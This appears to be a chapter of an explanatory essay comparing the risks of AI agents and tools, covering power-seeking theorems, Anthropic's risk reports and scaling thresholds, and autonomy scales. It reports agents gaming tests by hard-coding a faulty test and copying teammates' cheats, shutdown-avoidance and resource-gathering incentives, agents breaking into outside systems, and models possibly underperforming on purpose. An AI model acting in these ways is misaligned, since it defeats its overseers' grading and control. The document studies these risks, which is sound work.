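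An agent that sees its own error messages can finish jobs that a busy engineer would abandon, so the agent and the tool aren't exactly equal in capability, and some of the agent's extra danger may come from being more capable. The main difference, though, is that nobody chooses the agent's individual steps.

### Why agency could add danger

The usual argument goes like this:

1. A system that pursues a goal over many steps has reason to pursue instrumental goals, such as keeping its access and gathering resources.
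2. Its mistakes build on one another before anyone looks.
3. It works faster, and in more copies, than people can review.
4. So the same flaw in a model does more damage in an agent than in a tool.

Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed the first premise, known as instrumental convergence, between 2008 and 2012. Suppose a company tells a coding agent to keep a website online for a year. The agent will fail if someone revokes its password during that time, so keeping the password helps. The same would be true if its job were to translate manuals or sell shoes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) adds self-preservation, self-improvement and control over one's surroundings to the list of things that help with almost any goal. None of this requires malice. A tool built on the same model might also recommend creating a spare password, but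 an engineer would have to create it and might first ask why it was needed.

### The mathematics of keeping options open

Alexander Turner and colleagues gave this idea a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They define the power of a situation s as what a perfect planner could achieve from there, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E_R [ V*_R(s) − R(s) ]

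R is a reward function, which assigns a number to every situation. V*_R(s) is the most reward a planner could collect from s onwards. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present situation, which the planner can no longer change. E_R is the average over reward functions. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future reward counts, and the fraction in front keeps the scale the same for every γ.

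Suppose a system can either switch itself off for good or stay on and reach one of three other permanent outcomes. We draw a random reward between 0 and 1 for each outcome.

1. Being off leads to only one outcome, whose average reward is 0.5. Its power is 0.5.
2. Staying on lets the planner pick the best of three outcomes. The best of three random numbers averages 0.75, so the power is 0.75.
3. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best of all, and three of them require staying on. A perfect planner that cares enough about the future therefore stays on under three quarters of the reward functions.

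With 99 outcomes instead of three, the proportion is 99%. The result doesn't require the rewards to be drawn evenly. If we take almost any reward function and shuffle its rewards among the outcomes, most of the shuffled versions favour staying on. But the result does depend on γ, the weight the planner gives to future rewards. A planner that counts only the reward from its next step gains nothing by keeping its options open, which is a good reason to expect less trouble from a system that answers one question than from one that works for a year.

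Critics have mostly attacked the theorem's assumptions. Developers don't choose goals at random, and they could deliberately reward a system for switching off when asked. The theorem also assumes perfect planning, but trained networks make mistakes and may not pursue the reward at all, as the program that ran past the coin showed. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the requirement of perfect planning and showed that the tendency remains for any decision procedure that people could easily redirect towards other goals. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023) assumed that a system learns some goal consistent with its training rewards, and proved that it would then probably avoid being shut down in a new situation. Their proof also needs simplifying assumptions, and the studies of language models' preferences cast doubt on one of them, that the system has a stable goal.

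The philosopher Dmitri Gallow questioned the conclusion in *Instrumental Divergence*. He found that agents with random desires would tend to keep their choices open and protect their desires from change, but he found no such tendency to gather resources or improve themselves. So the theorems explain why staying on is useful for many goals, but we can't use them to estimate how likely a particular coding agent is to resist being switched off. Observed behaviour is more worrying. By the summer of 2026, AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes groups of agents that worked together to get resources and internet access.

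### Errors and speed

The second premise rests partly on arithmetic. If a model gets 99% of its steps right, its chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If an engineer catches nine mistakes out of ten, the chance rises to about 90%. This exaggerates the benefit of checking, because agents can find some of their own mistakes by running tests and engineers get tired. The chance falls back to 37% if the engineer approves everything, and Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people check a system's answers less as they come to trust it.

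Agents can do more than they can do reliably, and Skorburg (2026) argues in *Will AI Harm Us?* that this gap protects us, for now, from an AI takeover. A plan to seize power would have so many steps that an agent would probably fail at one of them. Mistakes therefore make elaborate schemes less likely to succeed, though they also make accidents more likely. Skorburg doesn't expect the gap to last.

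Speed gives companies a reason to remove the reviewer. Branwen considers a trading program in which a person's checks take half the time of each decision. However fast the program becomes, decisions can be at most twice as fast as they are now unless the company removes the person. He cites the American broker Knight Capital, where a faulty trading program lost more than $440 million in about 45 minutes in August 2012. The program could do this without long-term plans because it placed orders faster than anyone could work out what was wrong. Speed and permissions can be enough to cause a disaster, whether or not the argument about instrumental goals is right.

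### Cheating that spreads between agents

Companies increasingly run agents in teams, where one agent's output becomes another's input. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how this affects a form of misconduct called reward hacking, in which an agent earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded. The study included 17 experiments, with plans fixed in advance, on 20,111 agents running six commercial models.

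Each agent had to write a program that passed some tests, but one test required a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Agents were told not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could report the faulty test or submit a correct program that failed it. An agent cheated if it wrote code that gave the wrong answer only for that test.

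Some agents worked alone, while others belonged to teams and could open a file showing the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. The table shows results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which Vaid used in most of the experiments. The results come from several experiments, so small differences between rows don't mean much.

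| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
| A cheat with no label and the same warning | 20% |

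Agents also cheated without an example to follow. In the first round, when the shared file was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. The sentence was true, and a manager might easily have written it. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Without it, 4 of 68 team members with an empty file did.

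Agents may copy the cheat because they take the "accepted" label as permission, or because the teammate's code shows them how to pass a test that honest code can't pass. The label clearly matters, since changing it changed how many agents copied the same cheat. But agents often copied rejected cheats too, so seeing the method probably matters as well.

In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On one programming problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but only to 12% if honest agents posted warnings. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating evidently depends a great deal on the task.

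The results also varied by model. The OpenAI models all cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Another study that Vaid cites found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats much more often than an OpenAI model did, so the evidence is too mixed to rank the companies.

These experiments support the second and third premises better than the first. The agents passed on a bad solution that no person read before the next agent did, but they weren't protecting their access or gathering resources. An engineer who saw a program return a fixed number for one particular test might well have stopped it, but the study had no condition with a human reviewer, so we can't say how often. The experiments also covered only programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of them the researcher planted the first cheat.

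### What keeps the risk low at present?

Recent assessments of Anthropic's models suggest that the safety of current agents depends more on what they can't yet do than on their goals and the controls around them. If agency were the main source of danger, we'd expect goals and controls to matter more.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers whether the company's models might cause a catastrophe by acting against its intentions. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe unknown misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop some of the harm. A blog post about the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

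METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because alignment training or safeguards had worked. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

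The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Within those limits, the finding is uncomfortable because limited capability protects less with every new model, whereas a working safeguard should keep working for a while as models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold for automating AI research. Such thresholds, or tripwires, are capabilities that trigger an agreed safeguard.

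### Dangerous tools and harmless agents

A system can be very dangerous without being an agent. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that they had set a drug-design program, which normally avoids toxic molecules, to look for them instead. In under six hours it listed 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX, though people would still have had to make them. In 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used a model trained on DNA to write whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 worked. These viruses don't infect people, and the developers had left viruses that do out of the training data. A model without that precaution could be a serious hazard if someone misused it, even if it never acted on its own.

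When someone uses a tool to cause harm, that person supplies the goal and the persistence, and carries out the actions. Branwen quotes Bostrom's warning that a system which only answers questions could still give its operator immense power. The argument that tools are safer assumes that the user is a safeguard, which is false when the user intends harm.

Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on a system's intelligence, its goal-directedness, and its "affordances", meaning the range of things it can do. Their example of someone with no affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, who is fully conscious but almost completely paralysed. The example proves less than they intend, because many people with the syndrome can still move their eyes, and the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a book by blinking. Likewise, a chatbot that can only answer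 questions can do whatever its readers are willing to do for it.

An agent can also be safe, most obviously when it can do very little. A thermostat can only control temperature, and a chess program can only play chess. But some narrow agents can do real harm and still cause less of it than people do. Skorburg reports that Waymo's driverless taxis had covered more than 270 million miles by June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. On those figures, a person driving with a route planner is more dangerous than the agent that replaces them both. Waymo took more than a decade to reach that safety record, starting with safety drivers in a few sunny suburbs.

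This is an exception to the fourth step of the argument. Taking the person out removes a check on the machine, but it also removes the person's mistakes. For a general-purpose coding agent with a password to live systems, losing the check seems to matter much more, because nobody has tested such agents in real working conditions on anything like Waymo's scale. With the same model and the same permissions, an agent is usually more dangerous than a tool. But a difference in capability can outweigh this, since a tool that can design a virus is far more dangerous than an agent that can book a restaurant.

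### Can a capable system remain a tool?

If agents are usually riskier, an obvious policy is to build powerful tools instead. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this case in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). The institute, now called MIRI, was trying to work out how to give a very powerful AI safe goals. Karnofsky thought it had overlooked a simpler option. His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, and has no reason to trick anybody. He described both kinds of system as two-step programs:

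- A tool calculates which action would do most for some quantity, and then explains that calculation to the user.
- An agent calculates which action would do most for the same quantity, and then carries it out.

He argued that because the first step is the same, programmers could nearly always choose the safer second step. He expected even extremely intelligent software to work this way by default, because almost all existing software did.

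Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the institute's founders, replied that "just make suggestions" is easy to say in English but hard to specify in a program. If an AI recommends a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, no human can check the reasoning step by step. If the designers then reward explanations that users accept or predictions that come true, the program can earn more reward by influencing the users. For example, a route planner scored on how accurately it predicts arrival times might do best by sending everyone down slow, empty roads. He also denied that most software makes suggestions. A car's stability control brakes a wheel without the driver's approval, and engineers were more eager to build self-driving cars than better maps.

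Karnofsky and Yudkowsky were both partly right. The setting that makes Claude Code ask before each action is close to what Karnofsky had in mind, and switching it off changes the second step but not the first. The first step, however, doesn't look as he expected, because a language model has no readable list of options with a score beside each one. He acknowledged much of this in 2016, in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does, might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool, and that modern networks were much harder to inspect than he had guessed. He still thought the tool approach had some potential. Driverless taxis support Yudkowsky's point about what engineers want to build. But he had pictured programs that search through plans and score them, and today's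 systems grew out of predicting text.

Stuart Armstrong raised a different problem in *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose we ask a powerful tool for the best plan to achieve some goal with the resources we have. The tool is one of those resources, so for many goals the best plan would be to turn it into an agent and let it do the work. The plan could also be less explicit, and just lead us to consult the tool constantly and do whatever it recommends.

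A commenter objected that a tool told to do one finite thing and stop would stop, much as Google Maps doesn't give directions to Timbuktu when someone asks the way to Tunbridge Wells. Armstrong answered that stopping after suggesting a plan doesn't make the plan safe. That seems correct, but the prediction came true without a scheming tool, because people saw that a language model would be more useful with a command line and connected it to one.

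Branwen gave two reasons why people would turn tools into agents. The first is economic. Customers want a task done, and advice is only a means to that. The second is that agency makes a system more intelligent, because it can choose what to look at, what to practise and which experiment to run next. AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves, which made it about as good as a professional, and became superhuman only by playing against itself. Branwen adds a short proof that an agent can never do worse than a tool, because it can always choose to do nothing except answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when to hold back, which people worried about safety doubt.

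The economic prediction has held up very well. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe 2025 as the year when agents such as Claude Code and Codex became able to automate software tasks that take hours. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes many companies announcing an age of agents because customers and investors want one. The argument about intelligence is harder to judge. Today's models learn much of what they know by predicting a fixed body of text, without taking any actions, and reinforcement learning comes afterwards. Also, a system that learned by acting doesn't have to act when people use it. For example, a chess program can teach itself by playing millions of games and then just show a grandmaster the move it rates highest.

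In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler instead expected AI to develop as a large collection of services, each doing a limited task with limited time and resources. He thought that together they could do whatever a single general agent could, including AI research, without any one of them having goals for the wider world. By 2026, companies were dividing large jobs among many short-lived agents, roughly as Drexler had imagined. But they often used the same general model for all the parts, where he had expected mostly specialists. Vaid's experiments also show that limited tasks can still affect one another through shared files.

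### Scientist AI

The most detailed recent plan for a powerful non-agent is the "Scientist AI" of Bengio and colleagues. One part proposes theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to estimate the probability that a given statement is true. The developers would train the system to explain what people say and do, not to imitate them, because a model that imitates people may pick up their habits of deception and self-preservation.

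The plan tries to keep agency out in several ways. The training objective doesn't depend on how the world reacts to the system's answers, so the system gains nothing by influencing anybody. The system can also make its predictions for an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect. An election forecast made this way can't be an attempt to swing the election. This addresses Yudkowsky's worry about predictions that come true because someone read them.

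Bengio and colleagues suggest using the Scientist AI to help human scientists, to study how to build more powerful AI safely, and to act as a guardrail for agents. Suppose a coding agent proposes to delete some old customer accounts, and the Scientist AI estimates a 3% chance that this would destroy live records. If the company's limit is 0.1%, the harness blocks the command.

They also claim that their system would become safer with more computing power, whereas agents tend to become more dangerous. Its training objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data, and more computing power brings the system closer to it. But this guarantee holds only in the limit. A real system would only approximate those probabilities, and nobody would know how good its estimate was for a command unlike any it had seen. Even with perfect probabilities, someone would still have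 to decide what counts as harm and how much risk to accept.

A more basic objection is that a Scientist AI is easy to turn into an agent, as Bengio and colleagues admit. Someone only has to ask it which action would best achieve a goal, take that action, report the result and ask again. The same loop turns a language model into Codex. Whether the system stays a tool would then depend on who controls access to it, so the proposal needs security and laws as well as a good design. A Scientist AI also has to compete with agents that customers already like. Bengio and colleagues see global coordination as the only way out of that competition, and hope that a safe alternative would make such coordination easier to agree on.

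Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build a Scientist AI. So far the idea has influenced products much less than the economic pressure Branwen described, and none of the leading commercial systems of late 2026 works this way. Companies could probably adopt the guardrail soonest, since it works alongside agents instead of replacing them. Vaid's AI reviewer did a similar job and let through only one of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the shared file, and 59 of the 172 agents that read it went on to cheat, so a guardrail for a team of agents may have to hide what it blocks.

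## Which capabilities trigger stronger safeguards?

The leading AI companies decide how carefully to guard a model based on what it can do, without first settling whether it is a tool or an agent. If a model has a particular dangerous capability, the company should already have the corresponding protection ready.

In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to put safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay releasing or even building the model if those safeguards aren't ready. Holden Karnofsky, who argued in 2012 for building tools instead of agents, helped to develop this approach in 2023. He explained it in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

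### How an if-then commitment works

Karnofsky's main example has four parts:

1. **Threat.** A model could take the place of an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have that expertise at present, and very few of them want to use it to kill.
2. **Capability.** The model can advise a malicious person so well that he has a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Karnofsky calls such a capability a tripwire.
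3. **Test.** Researchers find out whether the model has the capability or is close to it.
4. **Safeguard.** The developer releases the model only in a form that reliably withholds such advice, even from someone determined to get it. It also protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, because anyone who steals them can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that can't do both should neither release the model nor store it.

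Testing is the hardest part. Ideally, researchers would ask two groups of novices to build a biological weapon, and give only one group the model. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers can replace the weapon with a harmless germ that is just as difficult to work with. They can also have a human expert play the AI over a chat program to learn which steps advice helps with most. In 2024 the most common tests were simply questions about biology and chemistry. Answering them is far easier than guiding somebody through making a weapon, so a low score is reassuring, but a high score is only weak evidence that a model could give that guidance.

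Karnofsky suggests two ways to deal with this. One is a buffer, where the safeguards are required once tests suggest the capability is near. The other is a "limit eval," the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. A model that passes might still be harmless in the real world, but nobody would have a practical way to show that, so the developer should treat it as dangerous.

The approach appeals both to people who expect dangerous models next year and to people who never expect them, because the sceptics think the commitment will require little more than some testing.

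### Six tripwires

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (December 2024), Karnofsky proposed six tripwires. He wanted each to involve a plausible threat, a safeguard that takes a long time to prepare, and a capability that might arrive fairly soon and that a limit eval could test for. He also looked for a real chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. His descriptions mostly make clear whether the system must act by itself, though he didn't sort the tripwires that way.

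| Capability | Must the system act by itself? | Hardest practical test |
|---|---|---|
| Advise a non-expert on making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon | no | Novices use the model on a harmless task of similar difficulty |
| Help a moderately funded state programme to match the best weapons experts of 2023 | no | Scientists with some training use it on harmless tasks that normally need top experts |
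| Raise a moderately funded state's hacking to the level of the best intelligence services | no | Hackers of middling skill use it to attack organisations that have agreed to take part |
| Find or exploit valuable software flaws dramatically faster | no, though it could | Security researchers use it and see whether they find flaws faster |
| Make professional persuasion much cheaper for each person persuaded | no, though it could do the talking | Persuasion experts use it to try to beat the best known cost per vote |
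| Do all the work of a top AI company's research teams at similar cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress by any means | yes for the work, no for the speed-up | The model attempts real research tasks, and the company tracks its own pace |

Only half of one tripwire clearly requires an agent. In the other cases, a person can supply the goal and carry out the actions, as the scientists did when they asked a drug-design program for poisons. Karnofsky considered tripwires for planning, coordination and evading oversight, which are closer to what people fear from agents, but he listed them only as possible additions.

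The list is a sketch, and Karnofsky thought the argument for very high damage was probably weaker for the two hacking tripwires than for some of the others. The 2017 NotPetya attack caused an estimated $10 billion in damage, and he saw a general downward trend in such losses. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

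### What the companies promise

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as current in December. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have revised their frameworks since Karnofsky described them in 2024, but the 2024 versions are useful for comparison because they attached quite different consequences to a threshold.

| Framework | Threshold | Consequence |
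|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026: autonomy | People rely heavily on AI systems that have wide access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to pursue goals by themselves and to deceive, so that sabotage could plausibly make a later catastrophe more likely | Anthropic publishes the systems' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the level of risk |
| Anthropic, July 2026: AI research | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly in large part because of automation | Ambitious security projects, logs of all important development work, systematic checks of the models' behaviour, and outside review |
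| Anthropic, July 2026: cyber operations | None | None |
| OpenAI, 2024 | "High" risk in any of four categories, after safeguards | No release |
| OpenAI, 2024 | "Critical" risk in any of the four, after safeguards | No further development |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | A "critical capability level" | The company chooses safeguards case by case, and may pause if they aren't ready |

Anthropic's autonomy threshold is unusual because it depends on how people use a system as well as on what its model can do. A coding agent might meet the threshold if the company let it work on training its successor, but a chatbot that uses the same model to answer one question doesn't. Karnofsky's tripwires would apply equally to both systems because they share a model.

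Anthropic also separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI research, it recommends that every leading developer make a strong argument that even malicious employees with full access couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic doesn't promise to meet these recommendations unless other developers do too. It argues that if careful companies paused, the least careful ones would determine how fast AI develops.

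### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its AI research threshold. As Zinner reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the policy applies if the company observes *or expects* a doubling.

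The doubling applies to the whole rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, a company normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, which is equivalent to 3 × 3 = 9 times the computing power. At double the rate, the company would make two years' progress in one, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. The baseline is the fastest rate of progress the company sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research.

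Anthropic's estimates had been close to the threshold for months. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the same document, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it thought a higher true figure was plausible. METR, which reviewed the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was accurate but less informative than "roughly two" would have been.

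In November METR published a much deeper investigation, which took 11 weeks and included interviews with about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

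Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue for a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. That argument becomes untenable only when the unreleased models are included.

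Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but neither took part in the investigation nor saw the removed evidence, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra also works out how much faster the researchers themselves must be going:

1. Better algorithms have to supply all the extra progress if computing power grows as before. In Anthropic's example, reaching 81 with computing power still tripling requires algorithms to become 81 / 3 = 27 times as efficient in a year. That is three normal years of improvement, since 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Cotra uses a range of two to three times the normal pace.
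2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that the pace of discovery is proportional to √(work × experiments). With no extra experiments, going two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much work.
3. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more work. Cotra guesses that the speed-up is now about tenfold.

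She calls the figure very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the assumption in the second step. But it fits with Anthropic's staff saying informally that AI makes them about 12 times as productive.

The range of 1.1 to 2.9 was too wide for anyone to say with confidence that progress had observably doubled, so it was reasonable for Anthropic to act on what it expected. Waiting for certainty would also defeat the purpose of a tripwire. According to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), a news briefing, the company admitted in an earlier filing that it had once noticed such an acceleration only afterwards. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. If Anthropic had expected slightly less acceleration, it could have stayed below the threshold without anyone being able to prove it wrong.

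When a model crosses the line, Anthropic must carry out the measures in the table, and an outside reviewer must examine any risk report that covers the model and leaves out important information. The policy requires a delay in only two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors but can't yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. In the second, all its competitors at this level can make such a case and Anthropic's protections are weaker than theirs.

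Half of this threshold concerns how fast a company is moving rather than any particular system, which is its most striking feature for the distinction between tools and agents. A company could cross it even if its engineers read and approved every line of AI-written code.

### Testing a model with or without a person

A threshold for hacking is better suited to an ordinary test. Suppose researchers build a simulated company network, harden it, and have a model try to break in without human help. Nobody defends the network during the test, and the researchers have switched off the model's safeguards. Switching them off is the right way to find out what the model can do, but we don't learn from it what a criminal with an ordinary account could get the model to do.

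Karnofsky's limit eval for hacking would give the model to human experts and measure what they achieve together. A test of the model on its own is harder to pass, because no expert steps in when it gets stuck. A model that can break into a network alone can presumably also help a person do it, so passing this test suggests that the model is dangerous as a tool as well as an agent. A model that fails may still be a dangerous tool, because it could be useful to an expert.

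By Karnofsky's reasoning, if the network were the hardest test available and a model beat it, the network's lack of defenders would not be a good reason to wait. The researchers would also need a harder network, because the old one could no longer show whether the next model was better.

### What tripwires do well

A developer can use tripwires without a theory of agency. Researchers can test whether novices with the model do better in the laboratory than novices without it, and they don't need to know whether the model has beliefs, guides its own movements or plays a role. They can also run the test before anyone gets hurt, whereas courts and accident investigators usually start afterwards.

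A thermostat and a route planner fall far below every tripwire, so they need no stronger safeguards, whether or not they count as agents. The chatbot and the coding agent are harder cases because a tripwire mostly applies to the model, and the two may share one. They should count as equally dangerous if the threat is advice about weapons, but not if it is a deleted database, so a company also needs rules about permissions.

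### Do the tests measure what a model can do?

A model that fails a test may succeed with a better prompt, further training or more software tools. These can all be added after the test, and customers who build their own harnesses will try many combinations that the developer didn't. Models also tend to fall short of their own abilities in long tasks, as Everitt and colleagues found with towers of blocks. A model might even fail on purpose. In its August report, Anthropic listed among the limitations of its argument that models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognize tests more often, than it believes.

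Tests can also overstate ability if a model has memorised the answers, so Karnofsky's primer recommends keeping test questions off the public internet.

Defenders of testing reply that developers can give skilled people time to draw out a model's full abilities, and leave a buffer for what they miss. This helps, but nobody knows how big the buffer should be. Anthropic's first policy used a factor of six. In October 2024 the company replaced this with a more general requirement, because the science of testing was too immature to support a precise figure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that AI R&D capabilities are also getting harder to measure. A buffer is also little help against a model that fails tests on purpose, since there is no limit to how much ability it might hide.

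Some developers rely on staff surveys as well as tests, which have their own problems. In February 2026, Anthropic argued, based partly on a survey of its employees, that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests. It disagreed with Anthropic's argument because the survey sample was too small and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

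### Thresholds that change

Anthropic has rewritten its thresholds for stronger safeguards several times since 2023. Its early policy had a threshold for "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly a model's ability to keep itself running and spread without help, and crossing it would have triggered stronger safeguards automatically. In October 2024 the company reduced this threshold to a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing, because it had decided that the capability at that level didn't justify the stronger safeguards. In the same update it added a threshold for a model's ability to do AI research. Since then, a model's ability to act alone has mattered less in the policy than what it could achieve by doing so.

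The AI research threshold has also changed repeatedly. Anthropic split it in two in March 2025 and revised it in February, April and July 2026. The July revision clarified that the threshold would not apply if progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and four months later announced that it had met the threshold.

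The biggest change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The new version made most such delays depend on what competitors do. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz charged that this broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

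Correcting a threshold is much easier to justify than weakening the response it triggers. The threshold for autonomous replication was an early guess, and keeping a bad guess would have wasted effort that could go into better protections. A company that no longer intends to keep a promise should also say so before the time comes to keep it. But companies commit in advance because they may later be under pressure to carry on, and a promise they can rewrite under that pressure offers limited protection. GovAI mentions that company frameworks have served as a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union, which a developer can't change by itself.

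### Ability, behaviour and blame

A model that can break into a network won't necessarily do so. If two coding agents do equally well on a hacking test, a tripwire based on that test triggers the same safeguards for both, even if one would attack a customer's network to finish a task and the other would stop and ask.

This hardly matters for most of Karnofsky's threats, because the person misusing the model supplies the intention, but it matters a great deal for a system that might cause harm against everyone's wishes. The argument for tripwires in that case is that if a test shows a model can't cause the harm, its intentions are irrelevant. Anthropic relies on this argument and expects early safety cases to rest heavily on what systems can't do. Once the argument no longer holds, the company plans to add evidence about monitoring and about whether its models tend to deceive, which brings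 back the difficulties of inferring goals from behaviour. By then AI may also be doing much of the analysis, and Anthropic warns that developers would have to consider whether a model had tampered with the evidence about itself.

Tripwires also leave most questions of responsibility open. They require the developer to protect a model, and Anthropic's policy requires its chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" to approve risk reports. But if a customer gives a well-protected model far too many permissions on a live database and the model deletes the records, the developer may have kept every commitment it made, and the customer has broken none because the commitments don't apply to customers.

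A tripwire can provide evidence of what a developer knew. If a company has announced that its model can break into hardened networks, it can hardly claim after such an attack that nobody could have foreseen it. A company that never ran the test could more easily plead ignorance, which is a good reason to make testing compulsory.

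## How is a deployed system's autonomy graded?

A company that has tested a model for dangerous capabilities still has to decide what to let the model do. It can limit the model to chatting with users or give it the password to a live database, and it can have an engineer approve every command or none. Researchers have proposed several scales for these choices. The scales treat agency as a matter of degree and grade the whole system as deployed, so the same model can get very different grades in different systems.

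### Five roles for the user

The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay on levels of autonomy defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without user involvement. The essay names each level after the user's role.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | How the user can control it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request, and acts on its own suggestions only if the user approves | Plans and directs all the work |
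| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edits the plan and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, asking for expertise and preferences | Gives feedback and can pause the agent, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Asks only when it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches a consequential action | Approves, refuses or supplies what is missing |
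| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off |

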